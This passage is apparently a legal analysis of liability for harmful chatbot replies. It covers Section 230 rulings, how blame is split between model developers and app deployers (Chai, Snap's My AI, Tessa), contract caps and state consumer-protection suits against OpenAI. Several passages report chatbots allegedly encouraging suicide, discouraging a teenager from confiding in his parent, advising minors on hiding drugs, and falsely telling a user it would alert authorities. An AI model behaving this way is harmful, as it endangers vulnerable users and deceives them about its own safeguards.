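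In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (March 2026), Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have written such lines without the scammers' inspiration, but he considered the language "still the creation of Meta" and refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. On the same day, he applied Section 230 to a companion suit, *Suddeth*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's algorithms spread the scammers' advertisements to more people.

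The despairing user's case looks stronger than *Bouck* on this point, because an advertiser can read an AI-written advertisement before running it, but nobody reads a chatbot's reply before the user does.

A company does not lose its immunity just because it uses AI. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* contrasts *Bouck* with *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a judge of the same federal court let X keep its immunity although it allegedly used generative AI to moderate posts. X was moderating other people's words, while Meta's tool in *Bouck* was adding words.

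*Bouck* is a weak precedent, though, because it is a trial judge's decision on a motion to dismiss. Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at Katten, call its conclusion that AI-generated advertising could be Meta's own creation "unprecedented". But Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* describes a nearly identical theory that survived dismissal in *Forrest v. Meta* in 2024.

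The claimants in *Bouck* also lost in the end. In June, Seeborg held that a federal securities statute barred their state-law claims if Meta had made false statements that led people to buy shares. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, calls this a familiar "switcheroo", in which the argument that gets a claimant past Section 230 defeats the claim on other grounds.

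Families suing chatbot companies risk a milder version of the same problem. If they argue that the company wrote the harmful sentence, they have a good response to a Section 230 defense, but they invite the objections about content and free speech that Garcia faced. Claims about missing safeguards are less likely to draw those objections.

Seeborg's views matter more than those of most trial judges here because he also presides over the *Lyons* case against OpenAI. His ruling in *Bouck* bears on the disputed flags in *Raine*. Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg replied that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not use that choice to claim it had "no idea what was going on". On that reasoning, a high risk score that no employee read might count as something OpenAI knew. Goldman thinks the judge gave too little attention to the question of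 when a machine "knows" anything. Seeborg also relied on how absurd the advertisements were, and a message that OpenAI's software gives a risk score of 51% is a much less obvious warning sign.

### A near copy of a web page

If a chatbot reproduces a paragraph from a website word for word, the website's author provided it, and the company has a good claim to immunity. Goldman reads *Bouck* as consistent with this, because Seeborg's reasoning concerned new material.

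Small changes to republished text can matter. Goldman, in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*, describes a Texas man who republished news articles about a politician, one of them under a headline accusing the politician of a dishonourable discharge. The politician said the man already knew the article was inaccurate. In 2025 an appeal court held that the man had not established immunity on the limited record before it. Goldman criticised the decision because he thinks the law can protect verbatim republication. But if the man wrote the headline himself, that part at least did not come from the news outlet.

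Suppose a medical website explains the risks of a drug and ends by telling readers to see a doctor before stopping it. A chatbot repeats everything except the last sentence, and a user stops taking the drug. The website provided every word the user read, but the chatbot's omission made the passage dangerous. Villanueva recounts that in *Henderson v. The Source for Public Data*, the Fourth Circuit refused immunity to a defendant whose own processing of public records had allegedly produced errors. A court that followed *Henderson* would probably hold the chatbot company responsible for the omission.

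In 2026, a German court dealt with a similar problem after Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, connected two Munich publishers with scams. Glyn Moody reports in Techdirt's *liability* series that the court treated the summary as Google's own content because it contained connections found in none of the linked sources. Germany has no Section 230, but an American judge would have to answer the same factual question of who made the connection.

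In *Raine*, OpenAI might argue that some of the information Adam received came from websites. Even if that argument gave OpenAI immunity for copied facts, it would not cover the replies that allegedly discouraged him from confiding in his mother, because no website wrote them.

### A character that another user wrote

The lighthouse keeper is a harder case because a real person wrote part of him. That person's content includes the paragraph about his past and any opening line they wrote for him. If the app only displays this text, it resembles the comments box on Roommates.com, and the company is probably immune.

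But the model generates most of what the lighthouse keeper writes. If the author's paragraph describes a gruff man who misses the sea, and he tells a user that life isn't worth living, the author supplied his manner of speaking but nothing that made the reply harmful. *Bouck* suggests that the company could not pass responsibility to the author merely because the author inspired the language.

If the character's author had instructed it to mock anyone who mentioned suicide, the company would have a stronger defense. It could say that it offered everyone a neutral tool and one user misused it. The claimant would reply that the model still produced the words, and that the company decided how readily the model follows such instructions. Existing law does not settle this. A court might ask whether the model added anything harmful beyond what the author requested, but that test would be hard to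 apply to months of conversation.

A court may answer this question first in a pending suit over images. Three teenagers in Tennessee allege that xAI's chatbot Grok turned photographs of them into sexual abuse material. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, describes the suit as a possible test of Section 230. If a user asked for exactly the unlawful image, xAI can blame the user more plausibly than OpenAI can blame Adam Raine for ChatGPT's replies. But the user did not make the image, and Section 230's definition of a content provider includes anyone partly responsible for creating the content.

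If companies were immune from claims over user-written characters, many families would have little recourse, because the only defendant left would be the character's author, who may be anonymous, unable to pay damages or 15 years old. The company would also have less legal reason to test how its model handles dangerous instructions.

### When the app recommends the character

The app may also have recommended the lighthouse keeper to a lonely teenager. Courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects recommendations of other people's content.

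In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died imitating a video that another user had made and TikTok had recommended. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania and nearby states, let claims based on the recommendation go forward because it regarded the selection of videos as TikTok's own expression. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court had treated some choices about what to show users as a platform's own protected speech.

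The argument suits chatbot claimants because a company contributes more to a reply its model composes than to a video it selects. The more firmly a company claims a chatbot's output as its own speech under the First Amendment, the harder it is to argue that someone else provided that output. Claimants have the opposite difficulty if they rely on *Anderson* while arguing, as Garcia did, that the output is not speech.

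*Patterson v. Meta* arose from the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022. Victims' families and a survivor alleged that the design of several social media platforms helped radicalise the gunman by feeding him extreme material. The companies replied that the families were trying to hold them liable for what other people had posted. A New York trial judge found the claim about design sufficient to survive a motion to dismiss, but acknowledged that the platforms might later prove to be "mere message boards".

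Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) reports that a New York appeal court reversed that decision in July 2025 and held that recommendation algorithms are protected editorial functions. The judges feared that ruling otherwise would create practically unlimited liability for other people's content. The Fourth Circuit had also applied Section 230 to recommendation algorithms that year, and the Supreme Court declined to review its decision. In April 2026 Quinn Emanuel still described the courts as divided, with *Anderson* on one side and *Patterson* on the other.

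Companies can cite the reversal in *Patterson* to defend recommending a character, but it helps them much less with the character's replies, because people wrote the posts that the gunman read. The concern about unlimited liability for strangers' posts is also weaker when the company's own model writes the text, though a model that answers millions of people could still expose the company to a great many claims.

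### A claim about missing age checks

If a parent claims that an app never checked a child's age, the first dispute is whether that claim treats the company as a publisher.

Claimants usually begin with *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021). Three young men died when their car crashed at high speed in Wisconsin, shortly after one of them had opened a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast they were going. Parents alleged that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100 miles an hour. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar the claim, because the parents were suing Snap as the designer of a dangerous product. Snap could have changed the filter without removing or editing any user's messages. Snap had also created the filter itself, so the claim did not depend on content provided by another user.

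An age check fits this reasoning fairly well, because a company can refuse an account to a 12-year-old without reading anything a character has written. The reasoning fits less well the closer the requested safeguard comes to supervising what other users post. In one suit that Goldman describes, victims of child abuse said that Apple should have built software to detect known images of the abuse in its customers' files. They called the lack of such software a design defect, but the judge said that Section 230 was among the problems with the claim.

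Two decisions about Airbnb show how fine the distinction can be. New Orleans required the company to verify that a rental was registered before arranging a booking, and a federal judge held in September 2025 that the rule regulated Airbnb as a booking agent. Less than two weeks earlier, a federal judge in Nevada had held that Section 230 conflicted with a county's rules on verifying and monitoring listings. An age check is more like the New Orleans rule because a company can apply it when a person opens an account and does not have to monitor content afterwards.

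Courts have recently favoured design claims. In April 2026, Massachusetts' highest court refused to apply Section 230 to the state's claims about Instagram's design, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. Two months earlier, a Kentucky court refused to dismiss similar claims against TikTok.

*Lemmon* has critics, and Meta is still contesting this kind of liability. After a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young woman's mental health, Meta argued in June 2026 that Section 230 entitled it to a complete victory, saying she had been addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*. Even if that argument succeeds, OpenAI could hardly use it, because a person who spends four hours a day with ChatGPT is mostly reading what ChatGPT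 wrote.

### OpenAI's plea and the missing ruling

In 2023, a senator asked Sam Altman whether Section 230 applied to OpenAI's product, and he answered, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework." Semafor's *A new lawsuit against OpenAI could challenge rule protecting online content* (2025) cited the remark the day after the Raines sued OpenAI. Three months later, OpenAI listed Section 230 among its defences.

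The Raines' lawyers can use this to embarrass OpenAI, but it probably has little legal force, because Altman was giving an opinion about policy and a judge will interpret the statute for herself. The plea is also weak evidence that OpenAI expects to win on this ground. Defendants tend to list every defence they might need, because they can lose the right to use one they leave out.

Character.AI seems not to have invoked Section 230 in *Garcia*. Semafor reported that the company had relied on the law, but an expert told Fortune (2025) that it had not, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025) reported that October that nobody had yet invoked it in the chatbot cases. Conway did not mention the law, which fits the later accounts better.

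As of early December 2026, no American court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own replies. Judges have ruled in disputes about those replies on other grounds. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a defamation suit over false statements by ChatGPT, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI because of the company's warnings and its efforts to reduce errors. In July 2026, a Delaware judge let Starbuck's suit against Google continue and said that the early stages depended on ordinary defamation precedents, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). These cases don't decide whether the Section 230 defence is available, but they cast some doubt on it, since a company that thought it had complete immunity would want to argue it early.

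A company denied Section 230 protection may have to wait a long time to appeal. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), a Ninth Circuit panel, in an opinion by Judge Jacqueline Nguyen, dismissed Meta's appeals from such rulings, which Meta had argued it could bring immediately. In Techdirt's *section 230* series, Mike Masnick objected that the panel had reduced an immunity from lawsuits to a mere defence against liability. He considers early dismissal the law's main benefit, because even a weak case is expensive to fight.

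If Seeborg rejects the defence in *Lyons*, OpenAI will therefore probably have to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before an appeal court considers it. The decision does not govern appeals in California's state courts, where *Raine* is pending. A company in those courts also usually cannot appeal immediately when a judge overrules its demurrer, though it can ask a higher court to step in early.

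### Bills to remove the immunity

In 2023, Senator Josh Hawley proposed the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have excluded generative AI from Section 230's protection. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Sunset Section 230 Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced in December 2025, would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. Neither house appears to have passed it, and it will also lapse unless Congress passes it before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

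Other proposals concern liability more broadly. In October 2026 a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The White House, by contrast, urges states in its 2026 framework not to hold developers responsible for what "third parties" unlawfully do with their models, as Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* reports. Such a rule could help OpenAI against the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her after long conversations with ChatGPT. It would protect OpenAI less against the Raines, because suicide is not a crime in California and the user who died was not a third party.

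If courts agree that Section 230 does not cover sentences a model composes, a bill like Hawley's would change few results in cases like *Raine*. It would still spare families from having to argue about immunity and prevent courts in different states from reaching different answers. It could change the outcome in cases involving near copies of other people's text, or characters whose creators asked for the harmful behaviour, because there a company can most plausibly say that someone else provided the content.

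Full repeal would affect social media far more than chatbots, because Facebook and YouTube would lose protection for billions of posts that other people wrote, while Section 230 probably does not cover most of ChatGPT's output anyway. Neither kind of bill would create a new claim, so a family would still have to prove that a breach of duty or a defect caused the death. Companies could also still raise a First Amendment defence, which Congress cannot repeal by statute.

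A new law excluding chatbots from Section 230 might hurt the families already suing. Courts usually presume that a statute imposing new liability does not apply to past conduct, and OpenAI could argue that Congress would not have needed the exclusion unless the old law protected chatbots. Congress could weaken that argument by stating in the bill that it was only clarifying what Section 230 had always meant.

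## Apps built on another company's model

Even if Section 230 doesn't protect a chatbot's replies, a claimant still has to decide whom to sue. That is fairly easy with ChatGPT, but many other chatbots are made by two or more firms, which can blame each other. Three chatbots that drew complaints in 2023 came from firms that had divided the work in quite different ways. None of the three cases seems to have produced a ruling on how to share the responsibility, and only the first involved a death.

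### Chai: an open model, made more emotional

In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man it called Pierre, who had grown anxious about climate change, had died by suicide after confiding for six weeks in Eliza, a chatbot on the Chai app. He had come to believe that Eliza and AI could solve the climate crisis, according to The Markup's *In AI We Don't Trust* (2023). His widow told La Libre that he would still be alive without those conversations. She also supplied chat logs in which Eliza encouraged him to die, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023).

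A group called EleutherAI trained the original model, GPT-J, and released it for anyone to use. Chai Research, the company behind the app, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to change how it behaved. One of Chai's founders told Vice that it would be inaccurate to blame EleutherAI's model, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

Companies facing blame seldom clear their supplier so readily, and Chai's co-founder was probably right about Eliza's manner. Chai also appears responsible for the lack of safeguards. A Belgian newspaper tested the app and found that talk of suicide never triggered an alert or a referral to a specialist service, according to a report in the AI Incident Database. After Pierre's death, Chai added a helpline message for dangerous conversations, and its other founder said the team had "worked around the clock"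 on it. Since a firm with only a handful of employees could add the message quickly, it could presumably have done so earlier. It is much less certain that the message would have saved Pierre. Vice found that the updated app still produced harmful material on request.

Another user may also have been involved, because Chai lets people write their own characters. Users wrote several of the app's Elizas, and it is unclear whether Pierre talked to one of those or to the company's default Eliza.

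### My AI: Snap's app, OpenAI's model

Snap added a chatbot called My AI to Snapchat in 2023. It relies on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology, according to the Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025), but Utah is suing only Snap. The state alleges that Snap tested My AI for an unusually short time and then misled families about its safety. In a Washington Post test using an account registered to a 15-year-old, My AI gave advice on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. The published examples concern sex, drugs and age rather than self-harm. Senior engineering managers at Snap called the rollout "reckless", according to Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*.

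West Virginia sued Snap in November 2026, mainly over the sexual extortion of teenagers (McElhinny, 2026, *West Virginia attorney general sues Snapchat over teen sextortion deaths*). The state also accuses Snap of rushing My AI to minors, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026).

A Snap spokesperson defended the company's chatbot, My AI, by citing its "rigorous safety" measures, according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). Snap also sued Utah officials in federal court to stop the state's case, but a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026 to avoid interfering with the state court, according to Bloomberg Government's *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026).

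Snap's *Early Learnings from My AI and New Safety Enhancements* (2023) reported that only 0.01% of the chatbot's responses broke the company's rules. Microsoft later estimated that people had sent My AI nearly 10 billion messages. At one reply per message, 0.01% would be about a million replies. Snap also searched for forbidden language, such as sexually explicit terms and hate speech, but its list did not name self-harm. A friendly answer can be dangerous without containing any forbidden words. Common Sense Media's *My AI* judged that harmful replies to accounts posing as minors were unlikely to trigger the chatbot's safeguards.

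Snap kept the conversations, scanned them and could restrict a user's access. Utah alleges that OpenAI also received users' prompts. If so, OpenAI may not have known when a prompt came from a child, but Snap had the birthdate on the user's account.

Utah cites OpenAI's published warning that its GPT-4 model creates "significant and novel safety challenges". The warning makes it harder for Snap to claim surprise, and it would help OpenAI defend against a claim that it failed to warn its customers. But the warning is so general that a deployer could not learn from it which replies to fix.

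Utah's main claims concern what Snap told consumers. OpenAI did not make those statements, so its absence from the case doesn't mean that Utah considers the model safe. A family suing over a defect could name both Snap and OpenAI. It might also have to name Google, since Snap has added Google's Gemini model to My AI, as ITmania reported. The family would then need Snap's records to find out which model generated a particular reply.

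### Tessa: an upgrade the deployer says it never approved

The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American non-profit, funded a chatbot called Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist who helped lead the team that built it, thought AI was not ready for these users, so the team wrote every reply in advance. "It couldn't go off the rails," she said in Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). A company called Cass ran Tessa without charge. (Gizmodo credited Cass with developing it too, under the guidance of Fitzsimmons-Craft and a colleague.)

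In 2022 Cass added a feature that used generative AI to compose new answers. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried Tessa, and it gave her advice on losing weight, which can make such a disorder worse. She sent screenshots to NEDA, which withdrew the chatbot in less than 24 hours.

NEDA's chief executive said Cass had never told the charity about the change and NEDA would not have approved it. Cass's founder said NEDA's contract covered the change. If NEDA is right, the public was using a different product from the one the researchers had tested.

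That would not clear NEDA entirely. In October 2022 it had forwarded a complaint that Tessa was sorting foods into healthy and unhealthy. Cass blamed the prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written that reply. Cass's founder also said that NEDA had reported a bad answer from the generative feature in early 2023, though NEDA's chief executive did not know which incident he meant. If the founder is right, NEDA had reason to know months before Maxwell's test that Tessa's answers no longer came only from its script.

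The roles in the three cases compare as follows:

| | Chai | My AI | Tessa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who trained the model? | EleutherAI | OpenAI, with Google added later | Unclear for the generative feature; the original had only prewritten replies |
| Who adapted it? | Chai Research | Snap, which added filters and an age signal | Cass |
| Who wrote the instructions? | Chai and its users | Snap; users can add a short personality | Researchers wrote the script; Cass controlled the upgrade |
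| Who could see the conversations? | Chai | Snap, and OpenAI according to Utah | Cass; NEDA saw screenshots |
| Who could have prevented the harm? | Chai, with earlier safeguards | Snap, by testing longer or excluding minors; OpenAI, with a safer model | Cass, by leaving the script alone; NEDA, by withdrawing Tessa earlier |

The deployer appears in the last row every time. It chose the audience and could have withdrawn the chatbot. The case against the supplier varies much more. It is strong against Cass, which changed a working product, and weak against EleutherAI, which had no contact with Chai's users.

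### What the contracts shift

Companies that sell access to their models use contracts to move much of the risk to deployers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make the customer responsible for judging whether the model's output suits its product and whether a person should review it first. Customers must also follow Anthropic's usage policy, and the company can suspend them if they or their users break it. OpenAI's services agreement (2025) makes customers responsible for what people do through their apps.

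The contracts also contain indemnities, which are promises to pay for someone else's legal defence and damages. Anthropic indemnifies its paying customers only for intellectual-property claims, such as copyright suits. The output indemnity in OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) covers the same kind of claim, so neither indemnity would help a deployer sued over a user's death.

Anthropic's customers promise more in return. They must cover claims related to any use that breaks the usage policy, and claims related to "Inputs", a term that includes whatever the app's users type. Because every chatbot reply answers an input, the clause, read literally, could make a deployer pay for almost any suit over a conversation, even if the deployer had followed every policy. A court might read it more narrowly, and the promise does not apply to the extent that a claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful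 misconduct, breach of contract or violation of law. Ordinary carelessness is not on that list, but California courts generally expect clear wording before they make one firm pay for another's active negligence.

Anthropic's terms cap each side's liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, including for negligence and strict product liability. Suppose an app's owner pays $200,000 a year for a model and has to pay a family $10 million over a death attributed 30% to the model. The owner might expect $3 million back from the developer, but the cap would probably reduce that to $200,000. The cap does not apply to indemnities, so if the owner had to indemnify the developer instead, it would owe the full amount.

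A contract between a model's developer and the company that builds an app on it does not bind the app's users or their families. OpenAI makes people who build custom versions of ChatGPT "solely responsible" for their instructions and the resulting output, but only "as between you and OpenAI". A teenager who uses a homework app usually has no agreement with the model's developer, and neither do her parents. They can sue the developer for whatever tort law allows, and the two companies can dispute afterwards who reimburses whom. A deployer could write its own terms so that users release its suppliers too, but such a release would meet the same obstacles as OpenAI's terms in *Raine*.

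### Dividing a $10 million award

An indemnity protects a company only to the extent that the firm giving it can pay. Suppose a jury awards a family $10 million and assigns 70% of the fault to the deployer, 30% to the developer and none to the user. The deployer has $1 million and no insurance.

Under joint and several liability, the family can collect the whole $10 million award from either firm. It would take $1 million from the deployer, which has no more, and $9 million from the developer. The developer's own share was $3 million, so it could claim the other $6 million from the deployer, but the deployer could not pay and the developer would bear that loss. If each firm owes only its share, the developer pays $3 million, the deployer pays the $1 million it has, and the family bears the $6 million loss.

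California uses both rules. Under Proposition 51, which voters approved in 1986, negligent defendants are jointly liable for economic losses, such as lost income and funeral costs, but each pays only its own share of non-economic losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship. When a teenager dies, the non-economic losses are likely to be much larger.

Strict product liability is an exception. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a California appeal court held that Proposition 51 does not divide the liability of firms in one defective product's chain of distribution. Each can therefore have to pay the entire award. The table assumes that $2 million of the award is for economic losses:

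| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability (California, strict liability in one chain) | $1 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| California, negligence | $1 million | $4.4 million | $5.4 million |
| Each firm pays only its share | $1 million | $3 million | $4 million |

In the middle row, the developer pays all the economic losses and 30% of the non-economic losses, and the deployer's $1 million goes towards its own share of those non-economic losses.

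Winning the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product could therefore be worth $4.6 million to this family, even after it has proved both firms at fault. The family would also have to show that the developer belongs to the chain of distribution, which California courts define broadly. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian explains that these courts held Amazon strictly liable for an exploding laptop battery because the company was "an integral part of the overall producing and marketing enterprise". But Ayanian also points out that such rulings concerned tangible goods. A developer could also invoke the limits of the component-supplier rule that Garcia used against Google.

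A shop can be strictly liable for a defective kettle that it only sold, and a deployer whose app adds little more than a logo to another company's model could be liable in the same way. The deployer would want to recover its loss from the developer, but the liability cap in their contract would limit how much it could recover.

### When the developer cannot take the model back

GPT-J is an open-weight model, which means EleutherAI published its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. EleutherAI could not read Pierre's conversations, suspend Chai or correct Chai's copy of the model. OpenAI and Anthropic run their models for customers, so they can at least end a customer's access.

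State attorneys general have asked 13 AI companies for safety testing and recall procedures by January 2026. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, the recipients included Chai AI but not EleutherAI. Recall procedures would make little sense for a developer that cannot retrieve its product.

An open-weight developer has a good defense against the claim that it should have noticed a user in crisis. Its defense against a claim of careless release is weaker, because a firm that cannot withdraw a product has more reason to test it beforehand. Still, a model isn't defective merely because it can write something harmful, since nearly any model trained on a wide range of human writing can do so. The claimant would have to identify a safeguard that the developer could have built in. The developer would reply that the deployer could have removed the safeguard through further training. That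 reply is persuasive if the deployer wanted a model without limits, but much less so if the deployer was a small firm that would have kept whatever protections came with the model.

Tying liability too closely to control could disadvantage developers that monitor their customers. Monitoring gives a developer knowledge that a family can use against it in a lawsuit, while a developer that publishes its model's weights and doesn't track their use avoids acquiring that knowledge. Courts could reduce this problem by judging the decision to release a model separately from what the developer did afterwards.

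### What should count as a substantial modification

Under the older Restatement that Florida's courts follow, a seller is strictly liable only if the product reaches the user without "substantial change" in its condition. This makes sense when it protects the maker of a power saw whose owner has removed the guard. But almost every deployer changes a model somehow, and if every change counted, developers would rarely be liable.

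The amount of retraining is a poor measure of a deployer's responsibility. A deployer could fine-tune a model on a million pages of tax law without changing how it responds to a suicidal user, while a few thousand flirtatious conversations might change it a lot. A better test is whether the fine-tuning made the particular harm more likely. Experts could run the original and altered models through the same conversations with simulated users in distress. If the original responded safely 95% of the time and the altered version 60%, the deployer would be responsible for most of the difference. If both responded safely 60% of the time, the developer could not blame the fine-tuning.

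Open weights make this comparison easier because a family's expert can download the original model without asking permission. With a closed model, the family would need the developer's cooperation or a court order, and the developer may have withdrawn that version. Chai said its fine-tuning made the model more emotional and engaging. That change would probably count as substantial if it contributed to Pierre's death. If GPT-J was just as likely to encourage suicide before Chai modified it, the fine-tuning would explain his attachment to Eliza but not the encouragement.

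A system prompt, the written instructions a deployer gives the model before each conversation, should rarely count as modifying the model. It doesn't change the weights, and developers sell models so that customers can instruct them. Telling a model to play a gruff lighthouse keeper is ordinary use, but telling it to ignore any mention of suicide is closer to removing a safety device, and the deployer should bear most of the blame for it. The developer might still have to explain why one sentence could disable its safeguard, since it could have tested the model against such instructions before release.

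A supplier that runs its model on its own servers can also replace it overnight, leaving the deployer with tests of a model that is no longer in use. NEDA says something similar happened with Tessa. A supplier that makes such a change without notice should be responsible for the new behaviour, whatever the deployer agreed to check at the start. If the supplier gives notice and offers the old version for a few months, a deployer that switches without testing has a much weaker complaint.

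## State attorneys general and the FTC: consumer-protection suits over safety claims

State attorneys general can bring a consumer-protection suit over a chatbot without proving that a conversation caused a death, whereas a family suing over a death has to connect the two, whichever company it sues. The state alleges that a company used deceptive or unfair business practices, and it can ask for penalties and changes to the product.

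Eight states filed consumer-protection suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each sued in its own courts, but the suits share lawyers and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Florida had already sued in June. California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive safety claims and public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

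### What the eight states allege

The states mainly argue that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states see a façade in the company's largely abandoned non-profit status, its unkept pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research, and the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, among other things. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT is adequately tested for safety.

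Some of the allegations closely resemble those in the families' suits. Arizona says ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents or friends. Iowa's petition cites two of the families' cases, one over a child's suicide and the other over a fatal combination of drugs, as Opsahl (2026) reports in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*. The states' suits also cover tax advice, violent attacks and AI agents that hacked into other companies.

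OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The company pointed to parental controls, break reminders and ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026. Fortune noted that all the states' allegations may concern events before that release. A state can still seek penalties for past conduct, but to get an order about future conduct it normally has to show that the problem is likely to continue. Common Sense Media helped the states on that point by reporting in October that some of the new teenage protections didn't work as intended.

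### What a state has to prove

Florida's suit against OpenAI is a good example because the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) sets out each legal test. Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act forbids deceptive, unfair and unconscionable practices in trade or commerce. Florida argues that free users count as customers because they pay OpenAI with their data.

To prove deception, Florida must show that OpenAI said, omitted or did something likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Because a statement only has to be likely to mislead, the state does not need to find a parent who read it and relied on it.

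Florida's courts have described unfairness in two ways. Under the older description, a practice is unfair if it conflicts with settled public policy and is also unethical, oppressive or seriously harmful to consumers. The newer one has three parts:

- the practice causes consumers substantial injury;
- its benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh that injury;
- consumers could not reasonably have avoided it.

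Most of the defences that make it hard for families to win are much weaker under these tests. It doesn't matter whether suicide breaks the chain of causation, because the state is not asking the court to hold OpenAI responsible for one person's death. A jury can't reduce an award because a teenager disguised a question, since the state's suit seeks no award for the teenager or the family. Section 230 doesn't protect OpenAI when the state complains about the company's own advertising, because OpenAI wrote the advertisements itself.

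To show "substantial injury," the state still needs evidence that the practice harms people, though it doesn't have to prove what caused any particular death. Florida's act also excludes claims for personal injury or death, which may be one reason the state added claims for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraud. To win damages on those claims, it has to prove causation much as a family would.

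The newer unfairness test resembles the risk-benefit test in *Barker*, except that the burden of proof would normally fall on the state, not the company. Altman has already more or less stated OpenAI's case on the benefits. According to Opsahl, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him as telling Politico that people should "accept some bad things happening" in return for what AI offers. Every unfairness case involves some comparison of harms with benefits, though his remark sounds callous beside a child's death. Florida would do better to challenge one missing safeguard than ChatGPT as a whole, because omitting a safeguard can bring no benefit at all.

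Whether people could have avoided the injury depends on who they are. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so it can argue that parents have been able to protect their children since then. Florida replies that a child's account need not be linked to a parent's, and that the free version didn't check ages at all. An adult whose delusions ChatGPT is reinforcing may be unable to avoid the injury.

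### Which safety statements could be false

Courts generally do not treat a company's vague praise of its own product as deceptive, because reasonable people don't take it literally. OpenAI's safety statements range from a general aim to fairly specific promises, and the specific ones expose it to more legal risk.

| Statement, as Florida describes it | Why Florida calls it false | How well a court could test it |
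|---|---|---|
| Safety is core to OpenAI's mission | The company put speed and profit first | Poorly, because it describes an aim |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Using it can lead to self-harm and addiction | Fairly well, since "by default" suggests protection without any action by a parent |
| ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing | OpenAI rushed releases and undermined safety | Well, from test records and release dates, once the court has a standard for "adequate" |
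| ChatGPT has human characteristics, as its use of "I" and emotional language implies | It is a machine | Uncertain, because users know they are using software and the claim concerns the chatbot's output |

The most specific false promise in Florida's complaint may have come from ChatGPT. Joshua Enneking died by suicide in 2025. Florida alleges that ChatGPT told him it would alert the authorities if he gave specific plans for an imminent suicide, and then did not. A reasonable person might well believe such a statement about how the service works. OpenAI could argue that a mistake by its model does not count as a promise by the company, but a Canadian tribunal rejected a similar argument in 2024, when it held Air Canada responsible for what its website chatbot had told a passenger about refunds. American courts do not have to follow that decision, and OpenAI could also raise the free-speech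 arguments from *Garcia* if the state relies on the chatbot's words.

Florida also cites the deaths of Adam Raine, Zane Shamblin, and Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. For its deception claim, the state can use these cases as evidence that ChatGPT was less safe than advertised without proving that ChatGPT caused each death. But its accounts come largely from the families' complaints and news reports, and no court has found them to be true. Florida also alleges that ChatGPT "never refused to participate" in Adam's discussions, although his parents describe an exchange in which it at first resisted.

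The research in the complaint has a similar weakness. In one study, chatbots gave supportive responses 90% of the time to a depressed teenager's plan to spend a month in her bedroom without human contact. That figure combines results from several chatbots, including ChatGPT, so it doesn't show how ChatGPT performed. Florida's better evidence is a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, whose researchers posed as teenagers and used ChatGPT itself. They found that it typically gave a brief warning and then harmful advice.

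### Children's data

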